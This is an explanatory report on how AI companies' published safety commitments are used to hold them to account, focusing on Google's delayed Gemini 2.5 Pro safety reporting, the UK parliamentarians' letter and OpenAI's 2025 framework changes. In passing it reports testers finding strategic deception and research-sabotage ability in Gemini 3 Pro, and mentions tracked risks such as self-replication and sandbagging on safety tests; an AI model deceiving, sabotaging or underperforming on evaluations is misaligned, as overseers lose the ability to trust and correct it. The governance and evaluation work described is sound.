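# Using AI companies' published safety commitments to hold them to account

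## What AI companies have promised in writing, and how critics use it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have published documents about how dangerous those models could become and what the companies will do about it. Some are pledges made to governments at international summits or at the White House. The rest are policies that each company wrote for itself and put on its website. Almost all of these commitments began as voluntary. Reporters, campaigners, members of parliament, state officials and lawyers still read them closely, and quote them against a company that seems to fall short.

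### Model cards and safety frameworks

A model card, or system card, is a document a developer publishes about one model, usually at or near its release. It covers what the model can do, where it fails, and what the company's safety tests found. A safety framework is a set of promises that also covers the company's future models. The company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, and which safeguards it will put in place once a model has them. Outsiders usually learn from the model card whether a model has any of these abilities.

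METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared companies' safety frameworks and looked for four components in each. The first is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk becomes severe and new safeguards are required. The second is security for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since anyone who copies them has the model. The third is measures to keep users from misusing a dangerous ability, and the fourth is a commitment to stop deployment if a model gains such an ability before the safeguards are ready.

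OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, which determine when a model needs safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a High model needs them before deployment, while a Critical model needs them already during development. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that, as the company's models approach High in biology, one could help people with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat. OpenAI may build such a model, but it has promised to put safeguards in place before releasing it.

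In OpenAI's plain-language definition, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity when, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI assesses this with a set of cyber evaluations and expert judgement. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. Astra's results were strong enough that OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out Critical. After more evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. This required stronger safeguards, some against hackers who might abuse the model and some to monitor the model's own behaviour.

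OpenAI both wrote this threshold and decided that Astra had met it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. Moving from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took further testing and a judgement call, so a threshold is less clear-cut than the word suggests.

### The promises in order

The first of the big joint pledges came on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden's White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fifteen companies had signed up by the end of that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and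 Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The sixth commitment led to later disputes over missing model cards. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, in which the companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, the limits on appropriate use, the model's effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

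That promise has two limits. First, it applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every flagship model since then. If the frontier moves with the industry, a company whose new model trails a rival's does not have to publish a report. Second, the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and it is unclear from the wording whether a single state's law would count.

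Later that year, the British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Anthropic had already released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, dates version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024 on its *Frontier Safety* page.

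Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, companies turned this scattered practice into a joint promise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024, though several press reports put the summit in February 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, and more had signed by February 2025. In its press release, the UK government mentioned Zhipu.ai, from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, before giving the full list.

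The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They also accepted eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full. Under paragraph I, they promise to assess the risks of their models "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph II covers thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes intolerable without adequate safeguards. According to a note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. The most drastic promise is in paragraph IV, where the companies agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep a risk below its threshold. Under paragraph VII, they promise to be open about how they carry all this out, except where disclosing sensitive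 commercial information would do disproportionate harm.

Paragraph VIII requires companies to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. On a strict reading, a company could comply by announcing that no outsider is involved, but it could not stay silent on the matter.

The Seoul text includes the word "voluntary" and a clause that a company's approach "may evolve in the future", provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons. Companies have often revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, and OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Critics who quote a framework against the company that wrote it have to check which version was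 in force on the date in question.

Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to address legal requirements of this kind. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the fuller account of its practices, including steps that go beyond the law.

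The newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they stay within bounds, for example by not hacking into systems they were not meant to enter. An internal team then checks whether the controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks the same thing. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports. The accord is mostly about who does the checking, whereas the Seoul commitments are about which risks to look for and when to stop.

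Trump's AI "constitution" creates no new regulatory requirements and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was "a start".

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Reuters reported in a story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI; Musk runs both.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for them. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee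 meet by that day to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### How a promise becomes a claim

Outsiders can judge a company's conduct against its own published promises and make an accountability claim, a public or legal demand that the company answer for the gap between what it promised and what it did. This tactic predates AI companies. In their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called it "accountability politics", meaning pressing powerful actors to live up to positions they have already taken in public. Part of its appeal is that critics don't have to persuade anyone what a safe release looks like, because the company has already supplied a standard.

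A complete claim has five parts. PauseAI, a group campaigning to pause development of the most powerful AI, made one such claim against Google in 2025 over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

1. The promised text, in the company's exact words. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes paragraphs I and VIII of the Seoul commitments.
2. The conduct, with dates. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card for it on 16 April.
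3. The alleged gap, meaning the argument that connects the words to the conduct. Most of the interpretation happens here, and a careful critic separates strong charges from weaker ones. PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I, and of breaking paragraph VIII outright by not stating whether governments had a part in the testing.
4. An audience that can impose a cost. A regulator can fine and a court can award damages; customers can leave, and legislators can write a stricter law. PauseAI had none of these powers itself, so it called a protest and argued that holding Google to account would help future AI regulation to pass.
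5. The remedy. A critic might want a missing report, the return of a deleted clause, a halt to a release, or money. PauseAI asked for accountability in general terms and did not name an act that would have settled the matter.

If the company then changes its conduct or documents in the direction its critics asked for, that change is a concession. A concession can be partial, and a company may make one while denying that it broke a promise.

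### What companies answer

Companies have three usual replies, and they sometimes use more than one of them at once.

A company can answer that it never promised what a critic says it did. The dispute then depends on how a few words are read, such as whether a release was "significant", whether a model was "within scope", or what "as appropriate" leaves to the company's discretion. In April 2025, for example, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a model card because it regarded the release as "experimental". Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments does not exempt experimental releases, but it requires an assessment before deployment, not a model card on the day of release. A company can easily rebut a critic who treats a late model card as a breach of that paragraph.

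The company may instead reply that it always reserved the right to change its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, describes the policy as "a public commitment". When the company moved away from some of its firmer commitments in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who works there, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". He also granted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. These can both be true, and the dispute is then whether the company can fairly rely on a revision clause when readers remember a promise. The Seoul commitments allow revision on the condition that companies publish their reasons, so a critic can accept that a company was free to change course and still ask where it published them.

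A company may also reply that it kept the promise. A Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through testing before release. OpenAI gave a longer account without waiting for a complaint. Before the February 2025 summit in Paris, it published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a report on its progress in keeping the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

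This reply is the hardest for outsiders to test because most of the evidence is inside the company. A critic can compare dates and check what model cards leave out, but cannot see tests that the company ran and did not publish. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors should be able to see unpublished tests. Under the accord, they report to a committee of the company's own board.

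## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the UK parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental", and let anyone use it for free. It said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests that day. Five months later, 63 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The disputed passages are only a few lines long, so much of the argument is about what single words mean.

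### Five weeks without a full report

Within days, Google opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and wrote on X that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap", as TIME later reported. Reporters asked where the model card was. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run the safety tests and that it publishes the model card at the production launch. She said Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, although this release was already open to all free users.

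On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the missing card with three pledges: the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, and a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 drew up in October 2023. Under the G7 code, companies promise to "publicly report" what their systems can do and where they fail. *Fortune* had also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, or to its American counterpart. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

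The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a version of the model that Google called "Preview". The card was eight pages long by TIME's count and six by *Fortune*'s. PauseAI's dated account, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, notes that it had nothing about outside testing. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google updated the card with a 17-page document that had results for specific dangerous abilities. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them or say whether any government was among them.

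The next edition, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, weakens Doshi's explanation. Google had by then released an updated model, and a footnote explains that the earlier one, previously called "Preview", would now be called "Experimental (03-25)", after its release date. So the April card described the same model that Google had released in March, and the model was no less experimental when it got a card on 16 April than when it was released without one on 25 March.

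The card also shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches them. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, and it promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. That is how an early warning should work, but people outside Google heard about it only after weeks of using the model.

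### How the letter came about

Members of Parliament were already asking about this in the early summer. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), from a site that republishes parliamentary answers, records two written questions. The first, on 24 June, was whether the government would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. The second, a week later, was about the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular. Feryal Clark, the minister who answered both, said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all the major developers.

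PauseAI's British branch then organised a larger campaign, in which volunteers emailed their own MPs and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) was published on 29 August, and TIME had exclusive access to it beforehand.

Press reports said 60 lawmakers signed the letter, but its own page lists 63 names. Only 14 are members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats, and eight of those were all the Green and Plaid Cymru MPs at the time. Twenty are peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and two are bishops. The largest group, 27, sits in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. The signatories came from several parties, including the Conservatives and Labour, but they were far too few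 to pass a law.

The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They based this on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain what role outsiders play in assessing risks. They also rejected the label "experimental", writing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker that put a vehicle on the road and invited feedback on the crashes.

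They made three demands of Google:

- define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part and exactly when they did their testing.

None of these three requests is in the Seoul text. Google had never promised a timetable or the names of its testers. The signatories were using an old, loose promise to ask for a stricter one, which is sensible, but it means Google could refuse all three requests and still argue that it had kept its word.

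The signatories were also careless about dates. They wrote that a "minimal" model card appeared "a month later", conflating the minimal card, published 22 days after release, with the fuller one, published after 34. The error makes little difference to the argument, but a campaign about the exact wording of a promise should get its own details right.

Google was one of several companies that had fallen short on safety reporting. xAI had published no safety report for its latest model, and OpenAI had published one 22 days late that same year. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was worried about other companies too and had picked Google for its proximity. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British constituents and their MPs might hope to get a hearing. There was also a case for targeting the company with the better reputation, since few people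 expected much of xAI or Meta, while many thought Google DeepMind was careful and did not know about the missing model card.

Miller's larger aim was a law. He told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary when the letter was sent, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to stay closer to the Trump administration, so the letter to Hassabis also served to remind Kyle of his pledge.

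### Google's reply

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments," and mentioned the Seoul commitments by name. The spokesperson said Google's models go through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2025) got much the same statement for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

Google gave TIME more detail, naming three of its outside testers: Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming in AI models. It also confirmed that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK institute, but only after the release on 25 March. In April, Google had not answered *Fortune*'s question about the institute. The spokesperson had described the institute's checks as part of Google's "development process", yet for this model they started after its public release.

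Google did not give dates for the testers it named, so it is unclear whether any of them saw the model before 25 March. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares how AI companies use outside evaluators, provided some detail, drawing on a survey of the companies and Google's own technical report. Google's testers covered cybersecurity, autonomous behaviour, societal risks, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. They could send the model prompts and read its answers with the safety filters off, but could not look inside it. The longest continuous access was between three and five weeks. Google paid the testers and let them choose their methods. Afterwards, its own staff took the data, rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports.

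The version used for this "pre-deployment" testing was the one Google released on 6 May, when people had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. The label is accurate only if "deployment" means the May update or the later general release. The signatories complained about this same ambiguity in the word.

### Whether Google broke a promise

PauseAI's charge that Google had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII was stronger than its milder charge about the "spirit" of paragraph I. Paragraph VIII lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of outside actors, and a company cannot comply with it by staying silent. From 25 March to 28 April, Google published nothing about whether outsiders had been involved in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then referred to "third-party external testers", which arguably disclosed whether outsiders took part but revealed little about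 how. Google did not say whether governments were involved until the end of August, though reporters had asked directly.

Google would have to base its defence on what the paragraph leaves out. The paragraph sets no deadline. It does not clearly require an explanation for every model, so a general description of how the company works with testers might be enough. It lists governments as one example among several, so a company could say that it had explained the role of some outsiders and was not obliged to cover them all. Google never made this argument in public and said only that it was keeping its commitments. But because the argument is possible, "explicitly" was too strong a word for PauseAI to use. The most natural reading of the paragraph still supports PauseAI, because a promise to explain something does little good if the company can wait until the explanation no longer matters.

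Commercial secrecy would have been a weak defence for Google. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive information, but that exception is in paragraph VII, on how they carry out their frameworks, and paragraph VIII has nothing like it. Naming a government institute would also reveal little to a competitor.

The case is weaker on paragraph I, which commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it but calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google says it ran internal tests before release. If so, it did the compulsory part, and outside testing was at its discretion. The signatories kept the words "as appropriate" in their own summary of the commitment, so they did not claim that Google had to use outside testers. The UK institute's claim is weaker still, because paragraph I mentions a company's "home governments" and Google's is American, even if its AI laboratory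 is in London. Giving the institute early access would have been good practice, and Google had tested earlier models with it, but the Seoul text did not entitle the institute to that access.

Google's account of its testing leaves open whether it ran its dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, or released the model based on results from the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, and tested it afterwards. In the May card, the company wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it "confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. It then published results for Gemini 2.5 without saying when it had obtained them. Google's framework allows it to rely on the older results, since the alert thresholds exist so that one generation's results can cover the next for a while. Google's general statement about pre-release testing does not settle when it tested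 Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it ran the tests only after release, PauseAI's complaint about paragraph I is much stronger than PauseAI knew, particularly as the cyber result crossed an alert threshold.

The Seoul text does not define "deployment". If it means the production launch, as Doshi's explanation implies, a company could give a model to all its users and put off anything due "before deploying" for as long as it labelled the product "experimental". No government can have meant that. The White House commitments are harder to avoid because they apply to "public releases", which plainly include an experimental release to the public. Nolan and Kahn thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to fall within their scope, so it is a little odd that the letter leaves out the White House commitments. The most likely reason is diplomatic, since Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit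 and a British parliamentarian has little standing to enforce a promise made to an American president.

Not everyone who cares about AI safety liked the letter. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows how AI companies handle safety, made three objections.

His most relevant argument was that Google had not necessarily broken any commitment. Google had promised to "publicly report" a model's capabilities, but not to do so on the day of release, and the White House commitments don't set that deadline either. He allowed that Google might have broken paragraph I, depending on how one reads "assess the risks". Some people replied that, in ordinary language, a promise to report on models implies reporting in time to be useful, and that if Google had meant "within two months" it should have said so. Others pointed to paragraph VIII, where the problem was Google's silence on government testing,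 and to TIME's discovery that the UK institute had not had the model before release. One of them inferred that probably no other outsider had it early either, but this is a guess, since Google had worked with private testers and could have given them access before the government.

He also objected that other companies were doing far worse. He reckoned Google was at worst third-best at publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. He may well have been right, and this bears on whom to criticise first, but it doesn't show that Google kept its promise.

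His most interesting objection was that public release is the wrong moment to focus on. He thought most of the danger came from what a company does with a powerful model internally before release, so a report on release day comes too late. His critics answered that Google had made promises about public releases, that these were the promises outsiders could enforce, and that failing to enforce them would teach companies to ignore future ones. They could also have cited Paragraph I, which covers risk "across the AI lifecycle", with deployment as only one stage, and so could support a demand for openness about internal use.

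Requiring reports on the day of release might also make safety teams rush their tests or drop more valuable work to finish the paperwork. Giving companies a month would avoid this, and the letter would have allowed it, because the signatories asked for a specific timeline and "within 30 days of release" is one.

Stein-Perlman eventually apologised for criticising the letter without having read everything, and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. He added that maybe he just did not care much about those particular commitments, and he still doubted whether the breach was worth a campaign.

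### What Google has done since

Google cut the wait for its first safety document from 22 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro to none with Gemini 3, which it released on 18 November 2025. Developers were already passing around a leaked copy of the model card early that morning, according to Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. The Stack quoted from a separate report on dangerous capabilities in its launch coverage, so that report seems to have come out with the model too.

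That is what the signatories wanted in practice, but they had asked for a published timeline. Neither the Gemini 3.1 Pro card nor Google's announcement of its new partnership with the UK institute includes one, so Google could be late again without breaking a promise.

Google came closest to defining deployment in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), where it wrote that it tests for dangerous capabilities for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. On a normal reading, this would have covered the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, even if that release was experimental. The phrase falls short of the definition the signatories asked for, because Google did not say what counts as external deployment, and because the phrase is about when Google assesses a model rather than when it publishes the results.

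Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon shows why the difference between the two definitions still matters. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google began with a small group of cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026. These vetted users had the model without its usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google published its account of the safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), 13 days after that first release. The letter's definition allowed this delay because the public could not yet use the model. But Google's own wording arguably covers the first release, since giving the model to outside organisations was surely an external deployment.

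Google has done least well at naming its outside testers. The Gemini 3 Pro report is still a large improvement on the 2025 cards in one respect, because it includes what the outside testers found. In the May 2025 card, Google wrote that outsiders also tested for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but it reported "solely on internal evaluations" in that area. Six months later it published unflattering findings from outside testers, who had found in Gemini 3 Pro a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances, and a greater ability than earlier Gemini models to sabotage AI research. Google's own experts judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did or at understanding its own situation.

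But Google identified the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell who found the deception or whether one organisation or several did the work. The testers also tested a "similar earlier version" of the model, not the one Google released. Google considered the released version not materially more capable. It gave no dates for the outside tests.

The names were available elsewhere. At the launch Google told the press that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, the same three organisations it had named to TIME in August, had assessed Gemini 3 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). TechRound added the UK institute. Readers still aren't told which organisation produced which findings. They can guess, since Apollo specialises in deception, but a safety report should give them this information.

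Google then went backwards in February 2026. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) mentions no outside tester or government body, and refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. Yet the newer model had improved at cyber tasks, and it succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use the facts of its own setting) that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google did rerun its own full set of evaluations and publish the results, but the card does not show whether any outsider checked them.

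Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with eight pages for the April 2025 document. It has a section on independent outside testing, and also discusses that testing under chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Another section covers Google's work with other third parties.

A formal agreement now exists, but it does not specify when the UK institute gets Google's models. In December 2025, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind would share models, data and ideas with the institute and do joint research on, for instance, how to monitor a model's reasoning. They did not promise access before release. In the Lords that month, Baroness Lloyd described the wider memorandum between the government and Google DeepMind as non-binding (Parallel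 Parliament). In February she said that the institute would have "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models (Parallel Parliament), but her description did not specify over whom it would have priority or how early it would get access.

The government is no more forthcoming than Google. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question from January 2026 that assumed the institute had received Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also shared their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such things, for commercial and security reasons. The demand for exact testing dates therefore faces government secrecy as well as companies' habit of withholding such details. Google could still publish its own account, as it did for TIME.

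### What the letter changed

The clearest effect came on the day of publication. TIME had an advance copy of the letter and put its questions to Google, which named three testers and admitted when the institute had received the model. Google had left the same question about the institute unanswered in April, and according to PauseAI's account, the reports it published between April and June didn't answer it either. Google might eventually have given the same reply for an article without 60 lawmakers behind it, but *Fortune* had already tried that without success.

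The letter's effect on the speed of later reports is much harder to establish. The faster reports came less than three months after the letter, which is consistent with it having had an effect. But *Fortune* had been pressing Google since April, and PauseAI had called a protest before the letter. Google was also rewriting its framework, and published version 3 in September. There was new legal pressure too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in the summer of 2025, calls for qualified independent evaluators to assess models for systemic risk, with some exceptions. That could explain the fuller treatment of outside testing in the Gemini 3 Pro report even without the letter. By the time of the Gemini 4 report, SB 53 was also in force in California. The letter probably added some pressure, since a headline containing "breach of trust" is bad publicity,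 but there is no way to tell how much.

The letter deserves little credit for the December partnership. Isaac and Larter presented the partnership as the next step in a relationship that began when the institute opened in November 2023. The memorandum around it also covers AI tools for British scientists and data for research, which the government wanted for economic reasons.

Miller's hope for regulation has fared worst. In October 2025 the government was asked in a written question to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect public safety. Narayan began the answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by saying that the institute tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with the companies.

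## Missing safety reports and loosened rules at OpenAI and xAI in 2025

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The next day it replaced its Preparedness Framework with a new version. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 with no safety documents. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but critics made different complaints about them, because OpenAI had written detailed rules that anyone could compare line by line with the old ones, while xAI had hardly any rules to quote.

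### OpenAI's rules after April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. Three kinds of ability qualified, and each has a High threshold:

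- **Biology and chemistry.** The model gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI owes the same protections, and must also guard against the model itself misbehaving before using it widely inside the company.
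- **AI self-improvement.** The model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Here OpenAI owes only the security controls.

The Critical level covers threats with no precedent. In biology, a model reaches it if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. In self-improvement, a model could reach it by cutting the time needed for a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised to halt further development of such a model until it had.

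OpenAI also studies five more abilities, which it calls "Research Categories", but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. They include a model copying itself and surviving without help, and a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the decision and can do so without the group, though the board can reverse it.

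### What OpenAI took out

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", and gave the testing of fine-tuned models as his example. Readers can check the word "quietly" by comparing OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with the new framework and its attached list of twelve key changes.

| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025 | On OpenAI's list of changes? |
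|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A tracked category with four risk levels | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Fine-tuned versions | OpenAI tests versions tuned for each kind of misuse | OpenAI fits its tests to the access users will have, "e.g." by fine-tuning if it will release the weights | No |
| A rival's unsafe release | No rule | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions | Yes |
| When to test | Continually, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before the releases the framework covers, and earlier if forecasts justify it | No |
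| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outsiders test if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | No |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | A lower priority | Yes |

Adler was right about fine-tuning, and the same criticism applies to audits and the timing of tests. OpenAI's list has an entry about giving "more detail" on how it tests models, but the entry does not disclose that OpenAI had dropped a promise. The Seoul commitments require companies to publish their reasons for such changes, and OpenAI gave none for the changes it did not mention.

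Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. It can remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, and it can also make the model better at a specialist subject such as virology. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". There is a decent argument for dropping this promise, because someone who can only use a model through OpenAI's servers cannot retrain it freely, so testing fine-tuned versions may be wasted effort. OpenAI also still promises to test a version that almost never refuses, which would reveal part of what fine-tuning can do. But that test doesn't cover the added expertise, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models even though it doesn't release their weights. Adler acknowledged that people could disagree about whether the tests were needed.

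OpenAI did run them when it released the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, keeping the narrower promise in a case it clearly covers. METR (2025) reviewed the methods beforehand and made 17 recommendations. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review.

Persuasion got more attention in the press. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 rules, a model was rated High if it could match the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had used persuasion for its first worked example, in which it held back a High model until safeguards lowered the risk to Medium. In 2025 it said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe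 harm, and that it would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of influence operations.

That is coherent, though OpenAI wrote the criteria in the same revision that removed the category. But these other measures mostly apply to models already in use, whereas the old rule could have stopped a model's release.

### The clause about rivals

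The new clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then change the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It attached four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
2. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
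4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

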